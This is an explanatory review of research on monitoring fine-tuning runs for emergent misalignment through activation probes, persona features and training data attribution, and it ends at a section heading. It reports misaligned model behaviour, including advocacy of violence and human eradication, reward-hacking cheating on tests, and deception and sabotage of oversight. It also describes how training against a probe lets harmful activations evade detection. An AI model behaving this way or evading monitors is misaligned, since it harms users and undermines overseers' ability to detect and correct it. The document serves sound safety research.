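# Monitoring alignment-relevant representation changes during training using data attribution

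## What is being monitored, and why the training loss does not show it

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a language model does or represents. Researchers developed it to explain individual predictions and select useful data, and have more recently applied it to a safety problem. Further training can change how a model represents honesty, harmlessness or refusal while the loss, the usual measure of training progress, looks normal. To catch such a change, a developer would have to measure the model's internal representations during training, then trace the change to the responsible examples in time to act on them.

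### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model is a function that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model into a medical assistant with 10,000 questions and answers. About 9,000 of the answers are sound. The other 1,000 are fluent and confident but dangerous, and nobody has noticed. For example, one recommends an adult dose when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler.

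The loss on that example is L = −Σ log p(token | everything before it), summed over the tokens of the answer, so it is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. A gradient step, θ ← θ − η∇L, moves the parameters θ slightly in the direction opposite the gradient, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. (Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient first.) After the step, the model assigns the adult dose a slightly higher probability. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, perhaps 16, so sound and dangerous answers affect the same parameters in the same step.

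This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training on example answers. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains two other relevant methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their log-probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The difference between SFT and RL matters in practice for attribution, because the medical assistant's SFT examples are in a file before training starts, whereas under RL the model generates much of its training text during training.

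Many of the experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose scaled product is added to it: W + (α/r)BA. The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its scale. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at one point in training, and any measurement of change over time compares these checkpoints.

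### Reading a concept from activations

Given an input, each layer of the model produces a vector of a few thousand numbers for each token, its activation. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found a direction for harmlessness by pairing 30 questions with five instructions telling the model to be safe and five telling it to drop all constraints. That gave 150 activations of each kind. With m₊ and m₋ as the two averages, the concept direction is

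d = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖.

They then ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and averaged the activations into a single vector hₖ. Its projection, sₖ = hₖ · d, is the checkpoint's position along the harmlessness direction, and Δsₖ = sₖ − s₀ is its drift since before fine-tuning. If the medical assistant's Δsₖ falls steadily, its activations are moving towards those the original model produced when told it had no constraints. This doesn't show that the assistant also behaves worse, which needs a separate check. Nghiem and colleagues did this for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). The directions overlap, and the researchers caution against treating the scores as seven independent measurements.

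A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that reads a concept from activations. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), for instance, a probe for ambition in Llama-3-8B counts the concept as present when its output exceeds 0.5. Researchers can build a probe from a difference of averages, as above, or fit one to labelled examples by logistic regression. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried both on deceptive answers and got the best results from logistic regression. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no concept chosen in advance, is a separate network that learns to break activations into many features, most of them inactive on any one input. People then work out what each feature stands for.

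### Emergent misalignment

The main test case is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the user asks for ordinary help and the answer contains a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

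How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports misaligned answers on 20% of samples over 8 selected questions, and on 6% over 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the team picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% figure is therefore the better estimate of how widespread the behaviour was.

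In an influential control, Betley's team kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate educational purpose. Fine-tuning on this version or on secure code mostly did not produce the broad misalignment, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also recounts. The answers in the two insecure datasets are nearly identical, so the broad misalignment seems to depend on the intent the examples imply, and a filter that inspected only the code could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

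Neither the effect nor the control holds in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0%, the opposite of the expected order. Bad advice triggers the effect more reliably than bad code, and much of the later work uses it.

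In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define emergent misalignment more strictly. Fine-tuning must cause the increase in misaligned behaviour, both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and the change must not be a mere loss of ability. By this definition, the medical assistant is emergently misaligned if it starts telling bored users to commit crimes, but not if it recommends more wrong doses, since that is what it learned to do. Usually, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Domingues and colleagues stress that the resulting rates depend on the judge, the thresholds and the questions, so figures from different papers are seldom comparable.

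Data can also do this kind of damage in ways other than emergent misalignment. Ordinary instruction data with no harmful content can weaken a model's refusals, and an attacker can plant examples on purpose.

### Why the loss curve looks normal

The training loss is an average over the answers in the training set. That set contains no questions about boredom or dictators, so the loss does not measure how the medical assistant would answer them. Learning a bad training answer, such as the adult dose, lowers the loss just as learning a true one does. Holding back some of the 10,000 examples for validation does not help, because the held-out examples contain the same mixture.

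Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured how training loss relates to misalignment by fine-tuning several models on narrow harmful datasets. In most cases, lower training loss came with worse misalignment, so a healthy loss curve on such data is not evidence that the model is still aligned. They also varied the learning-rate schedule for one model trained on risky financial advice, to look for runs that fit the data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no meaningful difference.

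Timing adds to the difficulty. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, affected models had on average acquired 93% of the coding skill before misalignment became detectable, so a developer tracking task progress would have seen the task as nearly learned. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached that point at step 8 of 40, and its alignment then dropped sharply. Misalignment appeared earlier in training on reckless medical advice, after only 38.6% of the task progress, though this is partly because some test questions, about safety and harm, were close to the training material.

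The training loss is a weak warning sign of misalignment because it tracks how far training has gone, and in a bad run misalignment tends to grow with training. Nghiem and colleagues tested the loss by itself as a monitor and found that it did better than chance but missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints.

The direct alternative, questioning the model at every checkpoint, is slow. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) sampled 400 answers for each checkpoint they evaluated in *An Emergent Mirage* and had a judge model score each one. A monitor that reads activations from 115 prompts needs no written answers or judge, but someone must first calibrate it on runs whose behaviour is known.

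### Has the model changed, and which data changed it?

People often treat these two questions as one, but answering one may not help answer the other. If the medical assistant's harmlessness score drops between two checkpoints, the developer can tell from the drop that something changed and roughly when, but not which of the 10,000 examples caused it.

Data attribution estimates each training example's influence, meaning how much a chosen quantity would change if that example had more or less weight in training. This quantity, called the target, might be the probability of a harmful answer or the position along a concept direction. Influence can be estimated from gradients. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) explains that an example's gradient describes the update the model would make by training on it. An example whose gradient resembles that of a harmful answer may therefore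 contribute to the harmful behavior, even if its text looks harmless.

Researchers still need to test flagged examples by removing them, retraining the model and measuring its behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this with a dataset made up entirely of wrong career advice. Training on the full set produced a misalignment rate of about 45%, and removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed it. Removing the fifth that their method ranked most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, which still left the model badly misaligned. Removing the least influential fifth raised the rate to almost 55%. Since every example was bad advice, a method that only recognised bad advice would not have produced this ranking.

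### Counting errors

Nghiem and colleagues classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. Their test included 468 checkpoints from datasets that were not used to calibrate the monitors. Of these, 217 were dangerous and 251 were safe.

| Monitor | Dangerous, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 115 | 102 | 40 | 211 |
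| Seven concept directions | 213 | 4 | 5 | 246 |

The false negative rate, the share of harmful items missed, is 47.0% (102 of 217) for the loss and 1.8% (4 of 217) for the concept directions. The false positive rate, the share of safe items wrongly flagged, is 15.9% for the loss and 2.0% for the concept directions. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 74% for the loss and 98% for the concept directions.

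Precision depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are. Nearly half of these checkpoints were dangerous, far more than a careful developer would expect. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous, the same error rates would give about 98 correct alarms and 197 false ones per 10,000 checkpoints, and precision would fall to a third.

All three figures also change with the threshold for raising an alarm, unlike the AUROC (or AUC), which is the probability that a random dangerous item scores above a random safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. It is 0.763 for the loss and 0.989 for the concept directions. AUROC can also measure how well a method ranks training data. Reddy and colleagues found that a random insecure-code example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a misaligned Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model.

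### Five conditions

For attribution to work as a safeguard during training, five things have to be true together.

1. The change can be read from the model's internals. Nghiem and colleagues' results favour this, but Rao and colleagues, who tracked the LoRA weights through alternating phases of bad and good financial advice, saw a sudden turn in the first phase that did not recur later, and the weight changes did not consistently match misaligned behaviour.

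2. The responsible examples can be ranked. It is not enough to separate bad data from good, since some bad examples matter much more than others.

3. Acting on the ranking changes the outcome. Only retraining, or some other intervention on the data, can establish this.

4. The computation finishes in time. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, which is quick enough to screen a dataset before training. Correcting a run in progress is harder, because the model whose gradients matter keeps changing.

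5. Errors are few enough for the result to be useful. A false positive rate of 1% on a dataset of that size would throw out some 9,000 harmless examples, which a developer might well accept; stopping an expensive run on a false alarm is another matter. Misses can be costly even when they are few. Paulo and colleagues found that 5% of their bad-advice data, roughly 300 examples, was enough on its own to produce about as much misalignment as the full set.

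## Detecting change by probing checkpoints

Checkpoint probing means running one fixed set of prompts through each saved copy of a model and comparing the activations. Nghiem and colleagues built and tested such a system, the trait-space monitor. They fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA and tried to identify the checkpoints where emergent misalignment had set in, using activations alone.

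### From activations to an alarm

The monitor needs a concept direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. The researchers built each one as they did the harmlessness direction, by subtracting the model's average activations under opposite instructions. For power-seeking, they instructed the model either to maximise its own influence or to defer to human oversight. They asked the same questions under both instructions, such as whether to put all one's savings into cryptocurrency, so the topic largely cancels out in the subtraction.

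The researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt, at a single layer near the middle of the network. To choose the layer, they added each direction to the model's activations at several candidate layers and looked for the one where this changed the answers most strongly in the intended way while the text stayed coherent.

All seven directions come from the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed from then on. Every ten training steps, the researchers ran the 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint k to get its average activation hₖ. The prompts cover technical, ethical, emotional and everyday topics, and a few press the model to agree with the user. The drift along trait t, Δsₜ,ₖ, is again the change in the projection since before fine-tuning. The seven drifts, divided by the length of the starting activation h₀, form the drift vector:

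Δpₖ = (Δs₁,ₖ, …, Δs₇,ₖ) / ‖h₀‖.

The division matters because activation lengths differ by a factor of about 80 between the models.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of about 4,000, and h₀ = (2, 6, 9), which has length 11. Let the harmlessness direction be (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the power-seeking direction (0, 0.6, −0.8). A checkpoint of the medical assistant at (1, 8, 8) has moved by (−1, 2, −1). Its drift along harmlessness is −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4, and along power-seeking it is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. Dividing by 11 gives the drift vector (−0.13, 0.18). A copy of the assistant trained only on sound advice has moved by (0, 2.4, 0). Both models are about 2.4 units from where they started, but the second has a drift vector of (0, 0.13) and has not moved along harmlessness.

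The last component is a regressor, which predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. To fit one for each model, the researchers fine-tuned the model on four datasets, using three random seeds for each: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary school mathematics, and a mostly benign mixture in which some answers comply with harmful requests. To measure the actual rate at every checkpoint, they had the model answer 72 open-ended questions and GPT-4o judge the answers. The regressor behind the main result is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether honesty has fallen by more than a certain amount. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

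The researchers used the calibration runs to set the threshold at 6%, between the noise level of an unmodified model, about 1.4%, and the point near 8% where they consider misalignment obvious. The resulting labels are coarse. If the judge can score all 72 answers, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers is labeled safe and one with five is labeled dangerous, yet a count of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 15%. Some of the monitor's apparent errors near the threshold may therefore be errors in the labels.

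### The held-out test and the alternatives

Nghiem and colleagues tested on three datasets kept out of calibration: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation in professional advice, and "evil numbers", which are lists of numbers with negative associations. Both kinds of advice pushed every model over the 6% line, but "evil numbers" never did. The random forest's miss rate was 1.8% (95% interval 0.4 to 3.6%), and its false alarm rate was 2.0% (0.4 to 4.4%). These rates are less certain than they would be with 468 independent checkpoints, because the checkpoints come from only 36 runs. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed the line.

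The false alarm rate depends heavily on the regressor. Gradient boosting, another way of combining decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones, and a linear regressor did much worse on both measures. The two tree-based methods had looked about equally good on the calibration data, so a developer could reasonably have chosen gradient boosting, which raised nearly six times as many false alarms as the other.

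The researchers also fitted regressors to other measurements of the same checkpoints. One is total drift, ‖hₖ − h₀‖, the distance the average activation has moved in any direction. Another uses the "evil" direction, a persona vector (Chen et al., 2025) found by comparing a model's evil answers with its helpful ones. A third uses the main axis of drift, the weighted combination of the seven traits along which the calibration runs differed most.

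| What the regressor reads | Dangerous, missed | Safe, flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main components of raw activation drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main axis of trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| 256 SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
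| Size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The evil direction flags almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits do, but it also flags a quarter of the safe ones. The size of the LoRA update works no better than the loss. It is a crude measure of parameter drift, whereas *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks that drift along chosen safety and danger directions.

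The gaps are smaller when measured by AUROC. Total drift ranks a dangerous checkpoint above a safe one 95.9% of the time but still misses 24% of dangerous checkpoints at the 6% line, so much of its error comes from a badly placed threshold. The same is true of the SAE features, which reach an AUROC of 0.975 with gradient boosting but miss 41.9%. The SAE also had only 256 features and trained for a few seconds, so its poor results are weak evidence against SAEs in general. The persona features that researchers have found with larger SAEs remain candidates for an early signal.

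*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) got much better results from an SAE by using it as a filter. The method takes the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, removes the features that mostly reflect writing style, and measures the size of what remains. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this score separated runs with 1% harmful medical advice from clean runs with an AUROC of 1.000. The method needs no labelled examples but does need a clean fine-tune for comparison.

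### Harmless training that moves the model a long way

The evil-numbers runs are easy to classify as safe because that training barely changes the models. A harder case is benign fine-tuning that changes a model almost as much as harmful fine-tuning does. To create one, Nghiem and colleagues took a published dataset of first-person stories that endorse recklessness in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts. They trained each model separately on 1,000 reckless stories and on 1,000 careful ones. Depending on the model, 7.4 to 26.4% of answers were misaligned after training on the reckless stories, compared with at most 0.5% after training on the careful ones.

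The careful stories moved Llama 72% as far in trait space as the reckless ones, and Qwen 65% as far. Relative to its starting activations, Llama drifted further on careful stories than any of the other three models did on reckless ones, so no single limit on drift could work for all four. The monitor's predictions for the two kinds of story were much further apart. For Llama, it predicted a misalignment rate of 3.4% after careful stories and 16.3% after reckless ones. Over all 312 checkpoints, it missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones. Four of the misses were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. All six missed checkpoints had measured rates of 6.1 to 8.3%, close enough to the threshold for dangerous that label noise could matter.

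The explanation lies in the pattern across the seven numbers. Total drift is the length of a vector, so it doesn't capture direction. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of drift, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on misinformation gave 29.2%. Their profiles across the seven traits differed, and a decision tree can split on that difference, but a regressor given only total drift cannot.

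Which directions the monitor uses matters more than how many. The random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when given seven directions for traits such as verbosity, humour and warmth, and 43.9% when given seven random directions. With only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, it made as few errors as with the full set, and with honesty alone it missed only 2.8%. But with harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, which sound just as relevant, it missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one in Llama. The most useful traits also varied from model to model. These results suggest treating the readings as coordinates that happen to predict misalignment, and being wary of taking the trait names literally.

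In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested total drift more directly by training a model on harmful examples while penalising any movement of its activations. The share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%, while total drift stayed nearly constant and below the level seen in ordinary benign training.

An independent test of the trait readings was less favourable to them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran the published code on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that can reason before it answers. Each training set contained 6,000 medical answers, with a varying share of harmful ones. On Qwen, the power-seeking reading rose steadily with that share. All-harmful advice moved the reading further than all-correct advice did, and 20% of this extra shift appeared when a quarter of the answers were harmful,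 49% at half and 71% at three-quarters. But fine-tuning on all-correct advice had already moved the reading by about twice the extra shift, without making the model less aligned on Kaplan's questions about self-interest.

Kaplan calls the readings "sensitive but not specific" and recommends comparing them with a matched fine-tune on benign data. This can be reconciled with the extreme-sports result because Kaplan examined raw readings, whereas the monitor passes them through a regressor trained on labelled runs, including benign ones. The correct advice also made both models refuse fewer harmful requests (for Qwen, at least when it answered without reasoning), so some of the drift it caused may have been a real loss of safety.

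Kaplan also found that repeating a run with a different random seed changed some readings by about 20% of the full shift, so a modest movement in a single run is weak evidence of a real change. When 7.5% of the answers were harmful, four of the five tabulated readings were within 6% of their values after training on correct advice. The medical assistant's data is close to that level, with 10% dangerous answers, whereas the advice datasets in the held-out test contained only bad advice. The monitor's low miss rate may therefore not carry over to the assistant. Parekh's result at 1% gives some hope that a better reading of the same activations could detect harm in such a mixture, but it comes from much smaller models.

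### Timing and cost

Nghiem and colleagues compared the first alarm with the first checkpoint at which behaviour crossed the 6% line. The alarm came earlier in 4 of the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The lead was longest for Llama on financial advice, where it averaged ten steps, or one checkpoint.

So the monitor gives little advance warning, and its practical advantage is that it avoids the 72 written answers, and two judge calls for each, needed to test behaviour at one checkpoint. However, calibrating it for each model required 12 labelled training runs with 156 checkpoints between them, and so about 11,200 written answers. A developer who plans only a dozen fine-tuning runs might as well test behaviour directly.

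An alarm that coincides with the change can still be useful, because the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps and tested each one's behaviour. In 5 of the 7 runs that became misaligned, they could avoid the misalignment entirely by stopping at a checkpoint that kept at least 90% of the task performance.

A reasoning model's behaviour does not always match its internal readings. When three-quarters of the medical answers were harmful and Qwen reasoned before answering, Kaplan could not distinguish its answers from those of the model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the aligned answer on self-interest 30 percentage points less often, in line with its internal readings. A developer who checked the alarm only against answers given after reasoning would have dismissed it as false.

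### Where a calibrated monitor fails

The held-out datasets were new to the monitor but not very different from the calibration data. Calibration used bad medical advice, and the misinformation test included some medical questions. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical advice out of calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

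Calibration seems to depend most on having enough dangerous examples, even if they concern another subject. When the researchers removed all harmful advice from the calibration data but added the extreme-sports runs, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous advice checkpoints. When they left out both, it missed 68%. Llama then had three dangerous calibration checkpoints and Qwen and Gemma had none, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in those three models. Mistral still had 65, and the monitor missed 1.9% of its dangerous checkpoints. Removing a dataset changes other things too, so the researchers do not treat the shortage of dangerous examples as the sole cause.

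The monitor's miss rate rose to about 22% when the researchers switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Its ranking stayed accurate, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. However, drift that builds up over about 60 steps under LoRA levels off within 10 under full fine-tuning, and the monitor predicted rates that were too low. Lowering the threshold would have reduced the miss rate to 8.9%, but the researchers could find the right threshold only by using the test labels.

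A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating it on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Without recalibration, the original monitor caught every dangerous checkpoint of Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, and flagged 7.4% of the safe ones. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the models' size.

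When training started from an already misaligned model, the monitor never raised an alarm, probably because it measures change from the starting point and most of the harmful change had already happened. After recalibration, it flagged every safe checkpoint until the researchers raised the threshold for counting a checkpoint as dangerous well above 6%. With the threshold at 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones.

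Smaller changes also make the threshold less reliable. When GPT-4.1 reworded the instructions that define the traits, AUROC barely changed, but the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. In a longer run of 626 steps on harmless instruction data, an alarm based only on the main axis of drift falsely flagged about 69% of checkpoints. The researchers fixed this by adding a long benign run to calibration and giving the alarm the step number and the average drift per step. The alarm then caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless ones in any model. A linear classifier that used the seven-trait profile and the step number did worse, flagging 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

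All these results assume that a direction found before training still represents the same concept afterwards, which is often true. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes several studies in which tools built on a base model kept working on its fine-tuned versions, with exceptions. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probed for information about who wrote a text, found that base-model probes lost little accuracy on the tokens of the text itself but transferred only partially at the last position before the answer, which is the position the trait monitor uses.

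Probe directions may also become less accurate as training continues. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, but the monitor's main runs lasted only about 120 steps. Adding the monitor's score to the training objective would create a worse problem. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training a model against a fixed probe. The model's activations shifted until harmful answers fell on the safe side of the probe's boundary, although a newly fitted probe could still have distinguished them from safe answers.

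### Which examples caused the alarm

The monitor cannot identify the training examples behind an alarm, because it calculates the drift vector using only the checkpoint's parameters, the 115 prompts and the seven directions.

Looking at what the model trained on just before the alarm doesn't solve this. With batches of 16, the medical assistant sees 160 examples between consecutive checkpoints, about 16 of them dangerous. Because the data is shuffled, every earlier interval had roughly as many dangerous examples, and they all affected the parameters. The alarm goes off when the accumulated drift crosses a threshold, so the last 160 examples may have contributed no more than any others.

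The extreme-sports experiment established a cause because the researchers trained on two versions of the data. Doing the same for individual examples would mean retraining the medical assistant 10,000 times, leaving out a different answer each time, and the random variation between runs would probably be larger than the effect of removing any single answer.

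## Whether internal changes come before misaligned behaviour

An internal signal gives early warning if it crosses its alarm threshold long enough before behavioural tests cross theirs for the developer to confirm the alarm and intervene. Let a be the step at which the signal raises the alarm, b the step at which the tests would first detect misalignment, and c the number of steps the developer needs. The warning is early if b − a is greater than c. Suppose the tests would detect misalignment in the medical assistant at step 300 of 625, and the developer needs 20 steps. An alarm at step 250 is early because it leaves 50 steps. An alarm at step 295 leaves only 5, but it may still be worth having if the signal takes fewer resources than the tests. Nghiem and colleagues describe their trait-space monitor, whose average lead was 0.4 steps, as a screen of this sort.

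How far an internal signal precedes misaligned behaviour also depends on how sensitive the behavioural test is. If 0.5% of a model's answers are misaligned, a test of 72 answers will find none about 70% of the time, while a test of 1,000 will almost always find some. The same signal could therefore appear before the small test detects misalignment but after the large one does. A developer can also trigger the alarm earlier by lowering the signal's threshold, but this causes more false alarms, so a lead time means little without a false positive rate.

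### A persona feature that responds to 5% bad data

The best evidence of an internal change without misaligned behaviour comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. Among these, they looked for features that made the original model misaligned when their direction was added to its activations, and suppressed misalignment when subtracted from a misaligned model's activations. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role.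 The increase in its activation separated all the misaligned models in their comparison from all the aligned ones.

To find how much incorrect data causes misalignment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect answers. Their tests detected misalignment at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active at 5%, where the tests measured 0% misalignment. The medical assistant, with 10% dangerous answers, falls between the 5% and 25% levels for health advice.

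This result shows a change at a low share of bad data, not early in training. A separate model was trained for each share and measured after its training had finished. The model trained on 5% bad data never failed the tests, so there was no later failure for the feature to precede. Evidence of early warning would have to come from a run that ends in misalignment, with the feature rising at one checkpoint and the behaviour changing at a later one. The start of a run on wholly bad data is also not equivalent to training on a small share of it, because a model 5% of the way through that run has seen none of the good answers that made up the other 95% of the mixture.

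If the toxic persona feature rises while a model scores 0% on misalignment tests, the rise could be a false alarm, or the tests could be missing misaligned behaviour. Wang and colleagues' main test missed it in one model, which was trained to cheat on coding problems. The model scored 0% on that test while the feature rose, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

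The researchers had the advantage of knowing which misbehaviour to look for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still among the top 100, but a developer would have had to pick them out of that list. The researchers also caution that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, which makes the relevant change easier to find than it would be after long and varied training.

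*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful data amplified features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in all four models studied, most clearly in the middle layers. A detector limited to known features can miss misalignment that develops another way. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu constrained the features associated with misalignment during fine-tuning. This worked for one pass through the data, but with further training the misalignment returned despite the constraint.

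### Late onset and early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein's affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average by the time misalignment appeared, so a developer may be able to stop training before that point even without an internal signal. This result comes from behavioural tests at each checkpoint, so it shows that there is often time to act, but not that the model's internals change first.

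Twelve open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, were each trained on insecure code and separately on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A checkpoint counted as safe if the insecure-code model's average score was not significantly below that of the secure-code version (p ≥ 0.05). The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, and for Qwen3-235B it came at step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another.

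Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. At the end of training, one DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run scored 1.34 points below its twin but counted as unaffected because the scores were noisy (p = 0.205), while a Qwen3-235B run that scored 1.02 points below its twin counted as misaligned. Some checkpoints labelled safe may therefore already have been slightly misaligned, and the true onset may be earlier than 93%.

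Onset also depends on which behaviour the developer tests. Truthfulness, measured on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell significantly in 13 runs. Early stopping could prevent the drop in 11 of them, but in the other two it began when the model had learned 5.9% of the task in one run and none of it in the other. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the sentence completions, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the task performance without this misalignment. The medical assistant is closer to this case than to the coding one. Retained task performance is also an odd benefit to count here, since the task was to write insecure code or give reckless advice. A developer with mixed data would want to know how much of the useful skill survives.

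OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave Schreiber and Goldstein no intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice and were less successful. On 24 of their questions about harm, the largest apparent gain in alignment at the same or lower training loss was about 16 points out of 100, but it shrank to about 2 points on all 320 questions. Most of the apparent gain was noise from using too few questions. Both results can be true, because coding skill can level off while the loss continues to fall, which leaves room to stop early, and advice data leaves less room than code in any case.

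### Why smaller models show the effect in some studies

Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code consistently misaligned only the largest of their open models. Nghiem and colleagues found emergent misalignment in all four of their much smaller models, though the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Nghiem and colleagues | Schreiber and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the main result | Mostly bad advice | Insecure code |
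| Test | 72 open-ended questions | 720 sentence completions |
| Counts as misaligned | More than 6% of scored answers are misaligned | Average score is significantly below a secure-code twin's |

The data probably matters most, because Schreiber and Goldstein's small models also became misaligned when the training data was medical advice. The data's format seems to be part of the reason. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted training examples between advice and code without changing their content. For example, a wrong answer about who may donate blood became a function that returned the same wrong answer. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

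The format also affects what a detector should look for. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model by comparing its average activations. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. A monitor that tracks only the direction found on one kind of data could therefore miss misalignment caused by another.

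### A forecast from the first optimiser step

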